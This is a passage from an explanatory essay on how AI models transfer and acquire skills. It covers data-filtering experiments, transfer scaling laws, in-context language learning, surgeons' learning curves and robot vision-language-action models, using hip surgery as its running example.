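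Moonshot removed the security material late in training, though. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot removed security material from the reinforcement learning tasks and from "mid-training", a stage that follows the main pretraining, but kept general programming tasks. The new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. The extra programming practice may have taught the model skills that also work for hacking, or it may have brought out knowledge K3 already had (elicitation again).

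### Models trained on old text

Another way to keep a subject out of a model's training data is to use only old text, since nobody in 1930 could write about modern programming languages. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a "vintage" language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

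The researchers tested whether vintage models of several sizes could write programs in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 tries at each problem. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better. The vintage models improved slowly with size, but all their correct answers were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the input included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

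That one-character change is a small but real deduction. Python's notation is arbitrary, so the model had to get it from the examples, but the idea of undoing a shift was already in old books on arithmetic and ciphers. The vintage models may have had many of the ideas needed for longer programs but been too weak to combine them. The examples also showed only part of the language, so some failures could come from missing information.

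Some of a vintage model's weakness may come from scanning errors in its training text. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine scans of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Some later text also slipped through the filtering, so the 13-billion-value model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

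Levine and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This may be because events of the 1930s still depended heavily on things a reader in 1930 could know, while later events depended on them less.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this doesn't reliably remove what the model learned about later years, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Telling a broad model to ignore everything it knows about orthopedics would presumably fail in the same way.

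Some proposed tests require far more than short programs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes using how fast an AI that has seen nothing written after 1700 can work out the theory as one measure of progress in general ability.

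The date makes a large difference. By 1700, Newton had published his laws and had used pendulums to show that different materials fall at the same rate, a clue Einstein later built on. The geometry Einstein needed didn't exist yet, but a model could invent it, because mathematics needs no observations. But astronomers had not yet found the small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory fails to explain, and physicists had not found that light travels at the same speed for every observer. An extraordinary reasoner might write down general relativity as one possibility but would have little reason to prefer it to Newton's theory.

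Patel's test would be an excellent measure of reasoning if somebody could keep all later text out of the training data, but we would still learn little from it about surgery. A model could derive general relativity from a few principles and measurements, but it couldn't derive the sizes in an implant catalog that way.

### Why the results differ

Filtering reduced small models to guessing on medical exams but lowered Kimi's hacking score by less than ten points. One likely reason is that a good programmer can work out much more of hacking than a biologist can of medicine. Software follows rules that people wrote down, and a program's flaws come from its code. In Moonshot's test, the model also had three attempts at each task, and the source code and short hint it received contained most of what it needed. A medical exam question gives the patient's symptoms, but the candidate has to already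 know which diseases cause them and which drugs treat those diseases.

The removals also differed in thoroughness. Rathi and Radford filtered all of the training text, while Moonshot started with a model that had already finished pretraining. Among the medical filters, removing whole documents about medicine set the largest model back by a factor of about 30 in computing power, while removing individual words set it back by a factor of more than 7,000. Whole-document filters miss the medical phrases scattered through other text, and models can learn from those. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which picked up some basic French from occasional quotations.

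Ability is a third difference. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion adjustable values, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest medical model. A better reasoner should work out more of a subject it wasn't taught, as long as the rest of its knowledge is relevant to that subject.

Because all three things changed at once, we can't tell from the experiments how much each one contributed. Moonshot could separate them to some extent by pretraining a model of Kimi's size without security text and then giving it the same programming practice. If that model solved about 80 percent of the tasks, programming knowledge alone would be enough to rebuild most of the skill. If its score fell sharply, the released model must have relied on the security text in its pretraining data.

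A useful experiment would score different kinds of questions separately, because an average would hide the differences between them. A large model trained without orthopedic material should lose little accuracy on questions about why a screw comes loose, more on when to operate, and almost all of it on failure rates. If the model still gave accurate failure rates, the filter most likely failed to remove some of the orthopedic material.

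## How much orthopedic experience would a capable model need?

A model that is allowed to study orthopedics before its test can look up where the arteries of the hip run instead of having to deduce it. Reading alone has brought general models to about the level of a senior resident on written exams. Nobody has measured how many patients a model would have to follow after this reading to treat the next one well, so any estimate has to come from related evidence. For comparison, qualified surgeons seem to need about 50 operations to master a new technique for an operation they already know.

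### Measures of learning speed

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it received and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. If two models start with the same knowledge and reach the same score on a hip fracture exam, the one that needed fewer textbooks is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

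Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the whole field should make learning speed its goal. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" is an AI that can learn to outdo people at anything people do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They object to Chollet's use of human performance as the yardstick, and to his use of the word "general", since people adapt well only to a small range of tasks. They also expect specialized AIs to outperform general ones, and would use separate AIs to predict protein shapes and do laundry. On this view, a developer should train one copy of a fast learner on tax and another on surgery, because two tasks in one model compete for limited capacity. Cheng and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against that, since their model trained on six fields did about as well as the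 specialists. However, math and code are much closer to each other than protein shapes and laundry are.

How fast a model learns also depends on whether we measure time or cases. Goldfeder and colleagues write mostly about time. A model that practices a million simulated operations in an afternoon learns in little time but needs a great many cases. In surgery, the number of real patients matters most, because a beginner operates on each of the early ones.

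### A ceiling on error in the new field

Theorists have worked out when a rule learned in one field is guaranteed to work in another. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here h is a rule that answers yes or no, S is the old field (the "source") and T is the new one (the "target"). ε_S(h) is how often the rule is wrong in the old field, and ε_T(h) is how often it is wrong in the new one. Any two rules the learner could have learned disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between those shares across all such pairs, so half of d lies between 0 and 1. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of the two fields' error rates that any single rule can achieve.

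To prove this, let h* be the best single rule. In the new field, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½·d more often in the new field than in the old one. In the old field, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the formula.

For example, suppose a rule predicts which knee replacement patients will need a blood transfusion, and a hospital wants to use it for hip replacements. If the rule is wrong for 5 percent of knee patients, half the distance between the two patient groups is 8 points, and the best single rule for both groups is wrong for 2 percent of knee patients and 3 percent of hip patients, then the original rule is wrong for at most 5 + 8 + (2 + 3) = 18 percent of hip patients.

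The formula gives no useful limit on the error when a model moves from tax files to hospital charts. Suppose one rule always answers no, and another answers yes to hospital charts and no to tax files. They agree on every tax file and disagree on every chart, so half the distance is 1, and the upper limit on the error is at least 100 percent. Because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that an accountant's rules would fail in a hospital, but it does mean that success at tax work doesn't guarantee success there.

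Expertise may also fail to transfer between fields that are close. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that two fields can look alike even when no single rule does well in both, which makes λ large. For example, if a rule's only input is that some documents are missing, "wait" may be right for a tax return and wrong for a broken hip. A learner that can tell the fields apart could get both right, but the differences that let it do so also make the distance between the fields large.

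*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the theory covers only yes-or-no decisions and that the distance between fields is hard to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues approximated the distance by training a simple program to guess which field an example came from. The easier the guessing, the farther apart the fields. They tried this on Amazon reviews, training a program to recognize favorable reviews of one kind of product and testing it on reviews of clothing. The program made more errors when the product it had learned from was more distant from clothing.

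They also asked how much weight a learner should give the old field once it has some examples from the new one. The old field is most useful at the start. With values close to those in the review experiment, its ideal weight drops to zero at about 3,130 new examples. Beyond that point, according to their formula, even an unlimited supply of old examples does more harm than good. The threshold varies with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance would raise it to about 12,500.

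### What earlier training is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a similar pattern in language models and put numbers on it. At OpenAI, they trained some models on nothing but code in the programming language Python. They pretrained others on ordinary English text, then fine-tuned them on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well without the English. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fit the results:

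D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the amount of extra Python that would have helped the model as much as the English training did, and D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, excluding those that encode its vocabulary. The constants fitted to the data are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million values and 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. The English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model received. A graph in the paper shows about 1,000 times for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. The table repeats the calculation with more Python.

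| Python used in fine-tuning (characters) | Worth of the English training (characters of Python) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

Each tenfold increase in Python data divides the ratio by about 6.6. If the same were true of orthopedics, a broad education would save a model many cases early in its training but make little difference by the end.

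Earlier training helps more when it is closer to the new task. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the example, this increases the head start from 142 million to about 545 million characters. A model that had studied other kinds of surgery would presumably start orthopedics well ahead of one that had studied only tax. Larger models also benefit more from earlier training. Making a model ten times as large increased that benefit about as much as giving it 100 times as much Python.

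Some Python may have slipped into the English text, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. To check, the researchers estimated that hidden Python could explain the result if it made up about 0.3 percent of the text, then added that much more. If hidden code had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the head start. The head start grew by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the original effect was real transfer.

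When there was plenty of Python to train on, pretraining on English hurt small models. They never caught up with models trained on Python alone, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and compare it to an athlete who takes up a sport late, with bad habits. They didn't establish whether large models ossify, or whether better training settings would have prevented it.

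Later work has mainly added what the formula left out. It has no term for the amount of pretraining, and the researchers tested it only on Python. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion values from 15 stages of its pretraining on five kinds of data, and fitted a different formula:

L = (A·p^(−a) + G)·f^(−b) + E

L is the model's error in predicting the new material, p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the error that no amount of data can remove, and A, a and b are fitted constants. As pretraining grows, the term with p shrinks toward zero but G remains, so Barnett calls G the "transfer gap".

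The gap was smallest for new mathematics papers, at 0.17, and largest for invented biographies of people in a fictional world, at 2.57. The biographies were in ordinary English, but nobody could know their facts without reading them, as with the sizes in an implant catalog. Even with unlimited pretraining, halving the removable error on the biographies would take about 280 times as much fine-tuning data. The result for the house cat genome is harder to interpret, because its gap was only 0.55 although it looks nothing like English. Barnett attributes this to the genome containing little pattern for any model to learn.

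Researchers now use similar formulas to plan training. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to choose the mixture of subjects for fine-tuning, and *ATLAS* (2025) estimates how much a model's training in each human language helps it with others.

None of this gives the number of patients a model would need to learn from. The formulas estimate how accurately a model will predict the next piece of text, which is different from how well it would treat patients, and their constants have to be measured again for each pair of fields. A developer with a collection of orthopedic cases could measure them with fairly little compute by fine-tuning a model on 1 percent of the cases, then 10 percent, then all of them, and tracking how quickly the errors fall.

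### Learning a language from a book

A model can also learn from material in its input, without further training. Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesian Papua, became the standard test of this because almost nothing in it is online. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked for translations. The models' translations were useful but worse than those of a person who had learned from the same materials.

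This is close to giving a surgical textbook to the broad model with orthopedics removed, so it matters which parts of the grammar book the models used. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's translated examples from its explanations of grammar. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores, from 0 to 100, for overlap with a correct translation.

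| Material supplied | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but provided most of the benefit. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model could use the explanations effectively for translation. That seems slightly too strong, since the explanations alone doubled its scores. But they may have helped mainly by mentioning Kalamang words.

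Newer models can follow rules from a book, up to a point. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages, so no model could have seen them, and supplied complete rules for translating between them. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest sets of rules and the shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules approached the several thousand that a human language needs. It handled unfamiliar word order well, and most often failed by picking the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated. A surgeon's reference library is far larger than those sets of rules, so a model might understand every page and still take the wrong drug dose from it. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models may handle larger sets of rules.

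Using a reference book well may itself be a skill that transfers. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to translate several rare languages with a dictionary, example sentences and grammar passages in the input, then tested them on five unrelated languages with the same kinds of help. One model averaged 18 points out of 100 before training and 27 after reinforcement learning. A copy trained to imitate correct translations fell to 9, because it had memorized the practice languages and become worse at looking things up. Grammar passages were again the least useful material. For Kalamang, leaving them out lowered the score by about 1.5 points, while leaving out the dictionary lowered it by more than 8.

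Tax work involves a lot of looking things up, so tax training that includes this might teach a model to use an orthopedic manual better. Training it only to copy finished returns might make it worse at using one.

Reasoning doesn't help much without supplied material. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (November 2026) still describes the leading models as unable to translate Kalamang unaided, although it relies on scores from the original test.

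Professional documents are a harder test than grammar books. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks that depend on new knowledge in the input. GPT-5.1, the best model when the test came out in February, solved 23.7 percent of them. Each task has about 17 criteria. If a model must meet all of them to solve a task, meeting each one 92 percent of the time would give roughly the same score, so GPT-5.1 may have been learning more from the documents than 23.7 percent suggests.

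### Games without instructions

Residents also learn by acting and watching what happens. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest in Chollet's series of tests, measures this with small visual games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with people playing for the first time, and *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If people finish a level in 20 actions and a model takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or 25 percent, of the credit.

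*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 12.58 percent in a preview of the test, while most of the 1,200 human players succeeded. When the full test came out in March 2026, people could reliably solve the games, but AI systems still struggled without a lot of outside help.

The trouble may have been more with seeing than with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Google's Gemini then averaged 29 steps per level, against 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal, at 24 and 23. Five games are a small sample, and the change to text probably made them harder for people as well as easier for the model. Still, the model worked out hidden rules in about as few steps as people did, so it isn't a slow learner in every sense. Its weakness with images matters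 more for surgery than for accounting.

### Keeping what it learned

A resident who makes a mistake on Monday should operate differently on Tuesday, but a model loses what it learned from its input when the conversation ends. Continual learning, which would make such improvements last, still seems unsolved in late 2026. The common substitute is to have the model write notes on what it learned, which the software adds to its input next time.

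Notes work for facts such as "this hospital stocks only two brands of implant". They work less well for a large body of experience. If each patient's history, scans, operation and recovery take up 5,000 tokens, 200 patients fill an input of a million tokens. Petty and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy would fall long before the input was full.

The alternative is to train the lessons into the model. *SIEVE* (2026) is an attempt to do this with written material instead of thousands of examples. One of its tests uses about 50,000 tokens of the Kalamang grammar and 375 sentence pairs. Any such method has to avoid the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause.

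A developer can avoid much of the problem by saving up cases and retraining the model every few months. Patients treated between retrainings wouldn't benefit from one another's results. But retraining can combine the experience of every copy of the model, while a resident can't acquire the experience a colleague gained from their last 500 operations.

### Are models slower learners than people?

Sutskever's example of the teenager who learns to drive in about 10 hours is part of a long-running dispute about how much data people and models need to learn. By the age of 12, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. A resident must perform 50 hip replacements. If the same ratio applied, a model would need 5 million, roughly as many as are done in the United States in a decade.

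The main objection is that such comparisons leave out the 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what a red light means. Those years are like a model's pretraining, and the 10 hours are like fine-tuning. Comparing the 10 hours with everything a model has ever processed makes the model look like a far slower learner than it is. Once pretrained, a language model can often pick up a new notation or a programmer's conventions from one or two examples.

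Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on what they already know. They disguised the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple video game as meaningless shapes. People finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the most heavily disguised version. A learning program that started without such knowledge was mostly unaffected by similar changes.

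Those who think models really are inefficient can reasonably reply that if a person's childhood counts as pretraining, the model's pretraining must count too, and it was vastly larger. Some people answer that children also take in an enormous stream of sights, sounds and touch, which could make the totals comparable. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that deaf or blind people often have normal reasoning ability, which would be hard to explain if the amount of sensory data were so important. It also questions whether children learn quickly because they choose their experiences well, since what they choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

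Another proposed explanation is the brain's size. It has more than 100 trillion connections between its cells, and larger models need less data. But a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022 suggests that size explains only a little. By their formula, even an infinitely large model would need about 320 billion tokens to match the error of a model with 70 billion adjustable values trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That reduces the data needed by a factor of a little over four, but the gap to be explained is a factor of more than 100,000. The formula may not hold so far beyond the models it was fitted to.

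More computing can also substitute for experience. In 2024, a system called EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on a typical Atari game after about two hours of play. It learned to predict what would happen next in the game, then practiced and planned using its own predictions. It still did badly at some games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time. Learning hip surgery this way would require predictions accurate enough to practice on, and bodies are much harder to predict than Atari games.

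Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Somebody who wants to know whether today's training methods are as good as the brain's should count pretraining, and by that measure the methods look poor. A hospital that wants to know how many cases an existing model needs shouldn't count it, any more than it counts a resident's years in kindergarten. The developer has already paid for the pretraining, and every copy shares it. But good results with new notation are weak evidence about new operations, because pretraining contains millions of notations and hardly any direct experience of surgery. (Whether AI research will soon make models learn from less is a separate question.)

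### How many operations surgeons need

Surgeons' records give a better idea of how much experience the work itself demands. In 2015, Richard de Steiger and colleagues used Australia's national joint registry to study surgeons who had taken up the anterior approach to hip replacement, in which the surgeon reaches the joint from the front. Among each surgeon's first 15 operations, about 6 percent of the hips needed another operation within four years. After a surgeon had done more than 100, the figure was about 2 percent. The difference disappeared only after 50 or more operations.

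These surgeons were qualified and already knew the anatomy, the implants and how to choose patients, and many had presumably replaced hundreds of hips by another route. Changing the route was about as near as transfer gets in surgery, and it still took 50 cases. The residents' minimum is also 50 first-time hip replacements, probably by coincidence, since residents start with less skill and operate under supervision.

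Surgeons also need to keep practicing. In a 2014 study of hip replacements in Ontario, Bheeshma Ravi and colleagues found that complications were more common when the surgeon had done 35 or fewer in the previous year. They matched similar patients from the two groups and compared their results over two years. The hip dislocated in 1.9 percent of the less practiced surgeons' patients and 1.3 percent of the others'. Repeat operations were also more common, at 1.5 percent compared with 1.0 percent.

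Practice may not be the whole reason. Good surgeons attract more referrals, so a surgeon may be busy because of good results. Matching patients doesn't remove that problem. It is less of a problem for the Australian study, which followed the same surgeons as they gained experience, although those with poor early results may have given up the new approach before reaching 100 operations.

The link is less clear for broken hips. Kanu Okike and colleagues studied about 14,000 patients in one American health system in 2017 and found that those whose surgeons treated more hip fractures were no less likely to die. These patients are mostly old and ill, and their survival depends on how soon they have the operation, how well the ward looks after them, and the surgeon's skill. This is mildly encouraging for a model that can plan but not operate, because the 78-year-old woman's survival depends in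 large part on decisions.

### What reading can replace and what only cases can teach

A model can learn from reading almost everything that earlier surgeons measured and wrote down, including most of the ten facts about the 78-year-old woman's hip. The remaining facts are specific to her, and finding them out takes a scan or a blood test, not years of practice.

Written records can even teach some things better than practice does. A surgeon who has replaced 50 hips without a dislocation can't rule out a true rate of 6 percent, because at that rate about one surgeon in 20 would still see none in 50 operations. Detecting the difference that Ravi and colleagues found, between 1.3 and 1.9 percent, takes about 7,000 operations in each group, so no surgeon could notice it from personal experience. Copies of a model following 70 operations a year at each of 200 hospitals would see 14,000 in the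 first year, and a developer who obtained a large registry's records wouldn't have to wait.

Judgment falls in between. Published cases describe patients who were too frail for surgery, but they leave out much of what the surgeon noticed, and journals prefer unusual cases. The Kalamang results suggest that a model would learn more from many worked examples than from general advice on how to decide. Each example would have to include what the surgeon knew at the time, which treatment the surgeon chose and how the patient was doing a year later. Hospitals hold millions of such records, but the records have gaps, and nobody knows how each patient would have done under the other treatment. A model might need thousands of records to match what a resident learns from a few hundred patients. That would be poor sample efficiency, but training on the records would put no additional patients at risk,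 because those patients have already been treated.

The 50 operations in the Australian study are harder to replace. The surgeons had presumably read about the anterior approach before they tried it, but their early patients had about three times as many repeat operations. An operation note records that the surgeon prepared the thighbone and inserted the implant, but not how hard the surgeon pushed or what the bone felt like just before it cracked.

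## Can skill in language and reasoning become skill with the hands?

Many robots now run on software built from a language model, which helps them recognize objects and follow instructions, but they still need practice at the movements themselves. Surgical robots that work without a surgeon steering them have mostly followed a human-prepared plan or learned from recordings of people doing the same task.

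### What an operation note leaves out

To fit a hip implant, a surgeon hammers a series of rasps into the thighbone, each slightly larger than the last. The surgeon must use enough force to keep the implant from being loose, but not so much that the bone splits. Surgeons judge the right amount, which depends on how porous the bone is, partly by feel and partly by the sound of the blows, which changes as the rasp tightens.

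The surgeon sees only a few centimeters of bone through the cut, and blood can cover even that. The surgeon can't put back bone that the saw has removed, and has to avoid a large nerve behind the hip without seeing it. Pulling on muscle moves it, so a scan taken that morning no longer shows exactly where it is.

Even a detailed operation note would convey little of this, because "advance the rasp until it is stable" helps only someone who already knows what stable feels like. Recordings of movement are scarce too. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that operations with hand-held instruments usually leave only video. The da Vinci, a robot whose arms a surgeon steers from a console, does record movements, and surgeons used it for about 3.15 million operations in 2025. But privacy rules and proprietary equipment make these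 recordings hard to obtain. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that for over a decade the main public collection held three hours of demonstrations.

Video alone may not be precise enough to train surgical robots. *SurgVIL* (2026) trains them from openly available videos by estimating where the instruments were in each frame. Yee and colleagues put the error of such estimates at 6 to 12 millimeters. In their own simulated tests, a depth error of 2.7 millimeters cut a robot's success rate at lifting tissue from 81 to 19 percent.

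Touch may matter less in some operations than in others. For most of the da Vinci robot's history, surgeons at the console couldn't feel what the instruments touched, so they learned to judge tension by watching tissue stretch on the screen. Force feedback is recent, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the newest model received European clearance for it in September. Bone doesn't visibly stretch before it cracks, so an orthopedic surgeon can't rely on the same visual cue.

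In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or pass an intelligence test at an adult's level, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and only feels difficult because people are bad at it. Another possible explanation is a lack of data. People have published trillions of words, but there is no comparable record of forces and movements. If that is the main obstacle, collecting the data can remove it.

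On either explanation, some parts of surgery should be easy for a machine. Evolution didn't prepare anyone to make a flat cut through bone at an exact angle, and surgeons clamp metal guides to the bone to do it. Given the bone's position, a robot arm can make the cut without a guide. Holding a muscle aside without tearing it is much harder for a robot, even though it looks simpler.

### How a language model comes to move a robot

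A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model by training it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Each example pairs the camera images and the instruction with the robot's next movement, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that movement.

Google's RT-2 (2023) and the downloadable OpenVLA (2024) produce movements the way they produce sentences, one token at a time. They divide each direction of movement into small steps and give each step its own token. With 256 steps over a range of 10 centimeters, each step is about 0.4 millimeters.

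Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, instead built its π0 model by joining a vision-language model to a separate "action expert", which puts out continuous movements (*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, 2026). A newer version starts from Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion adjustable values, and adds an action expert with 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into the next 50 positions of the arm, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 positions, and then the model plans again from new images.

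The company's recordings include clumsy attempts and failures. People labeled each recording for quality and mistakes, so the model could learn what bad work looks like without copying it. When the robot is in use, the software prompts the model for top quality and no mistakes. A second model can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which is often clearer than an instruction in words.

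In a robot of this kind, tax training could affect the movements only through the language model, perhaps by helping the robot order the steps of a job or keep track of an instruction.

### What the language and images contribute

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a robot gains from starting with a good vision-language model. They converted nine vision-language models into robot controllers using the same simple method, trained them on the same recordings and tested them in three simulated environments. The table shows five of the nine. Calvin scores are the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, and the other scores are success rates in percent.

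| Starting model | Adjustable values | Calvin | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

Robot controllers built without pretraining did far worse in two of the three test environments, so pretraining on images and language clearly helps. Among the pretrained models, those that were better at answering questions about images also controlled robots better in Calvin, but there was no such link in the other two environments. Kosmos-2, the smallest model and one of the oldest, had the top score on SimplerEnv. Each model had only 96 attempts there, so gaps of less than about 14 percentage points could be luck, but the largest model trailed Kosmos-2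 by more than that.

The researchers also trained some of the models to answer questions about robots' actions and surroundings before training them to control robots. Training on one set of 667,000 questions, drawn from real robot recordings, improved a model's answers to such questions by 60 percent. None of the extra training sets made the robots better at moving, and most made them slightly worse. Similarly, a model could improve its score on a surgeons' exam without becoming any more able to operate.

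Vision was the weak point in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When they froze the part of PaliGemma that processes images, so that robot training couldn't change it, the model's Calvin score fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings (the table that converts words into numbers) made almost no difference. They conclude that language isn't the bottleneck. That is plausible, but they never froze the much larger part of the network that reasons about the words and images together, and they used no real robots.

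Practice on other robots matters less once a robot has enough practice of its own. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) taught a robot arm to move chess pieces, starting either from Physical Intelligence's π0.5 or from a model with the same design and language-and-image pretraining but no robot experience. After 10,000 demonstrations, both succeeded 60 percent of the time, but the paper compared them only at that large amount of data. Yee and colleagues varied the amount when they trained a surgical robot on live rabbits, with or without earlier practice on dead ones. The earlier practice reduced the robot's errors in predicting the surgeon's movements by 14 percent when it trained on a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference when it trained on half or more. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern with English and Python.

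### From one robot body to another

People can adjust to a longer tool within minutes. Until recently, a robot's skills were tied to the arms it had learned with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced "motion transfer", a method for learning from many different robots at once. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) writes that a small version of Gemini Robotics 1.5's successor adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

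Ai and colleagues tested a harder case, in which π0.7 had no examples of the robot doing the task. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry with small, light robot arms, but never with its longer, much heavier UR5e arms. π0.7 folded shirts with the heavy arms in 80 percent of attempts. Ten of the company's best human operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots, also tried the task on those arms for the first time and succeeded in 80.6 percent of attempts.

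The model π0.7 adapted what it had learned to the heavy arms. Operators had tilted the gripper on the light arms to pin the cloth against the table, but on the heavy arms π0.7 gripped from straight above, which suited those arms better. Its training had already included shirts, and other tasks on the same heavy arms, so only the combination was new. A surgeon who has replaced many hips from the side and starts replacing them from the front is in a similar position.

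Across all its tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at familiar tasks and 60 to 80 percent of the time at unfamiliar ones. An 80 percent success rate is a good start for folding laundry, but far too low for a surgeon to be allowed to keep operating. Removing the most varied fifth of the training data hurt π0.7's performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth did, so breadth of practice matters as well as quantity.

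General robot models have done far worse at surgery. Nelson and colleagues describe a suturing test in which π0, OpenVLA and a similar model from the chip company NVIDIA all did clearly worse than a small program trained only on about six hours of suturing. They attribute the result to differences between household and surgical work. Household robots mostly handle rigid objects under fixed cameras and can try again after dropping something, while surgical robots handle soft tissue seen through an endoscope, and many of their actions are irreversible.

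More than 50 institutions pooled 780 hours of recordings from 20 kinds of medical robot. After further training on these recordings, NVIDIA's model completed a whole suturing task in 25 percent of trials, which no other model in the comparison ever did. On a longer sequence of 29 steps on animal tissue, it succeeded at an average of 64 percent of the steps. If failures are independent, a robot would need to succeed at each step about 97.6 percent of the time to complete all 29 in half of its attempts.

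### Robots that operate by themselves

The first autonomous surgical robots followed programs. In 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University, sewed a live pig's intestine back together through small incisions. New Atlas reports that medical staff had marked the tissue beforehand and that the robot followed a blueprint.

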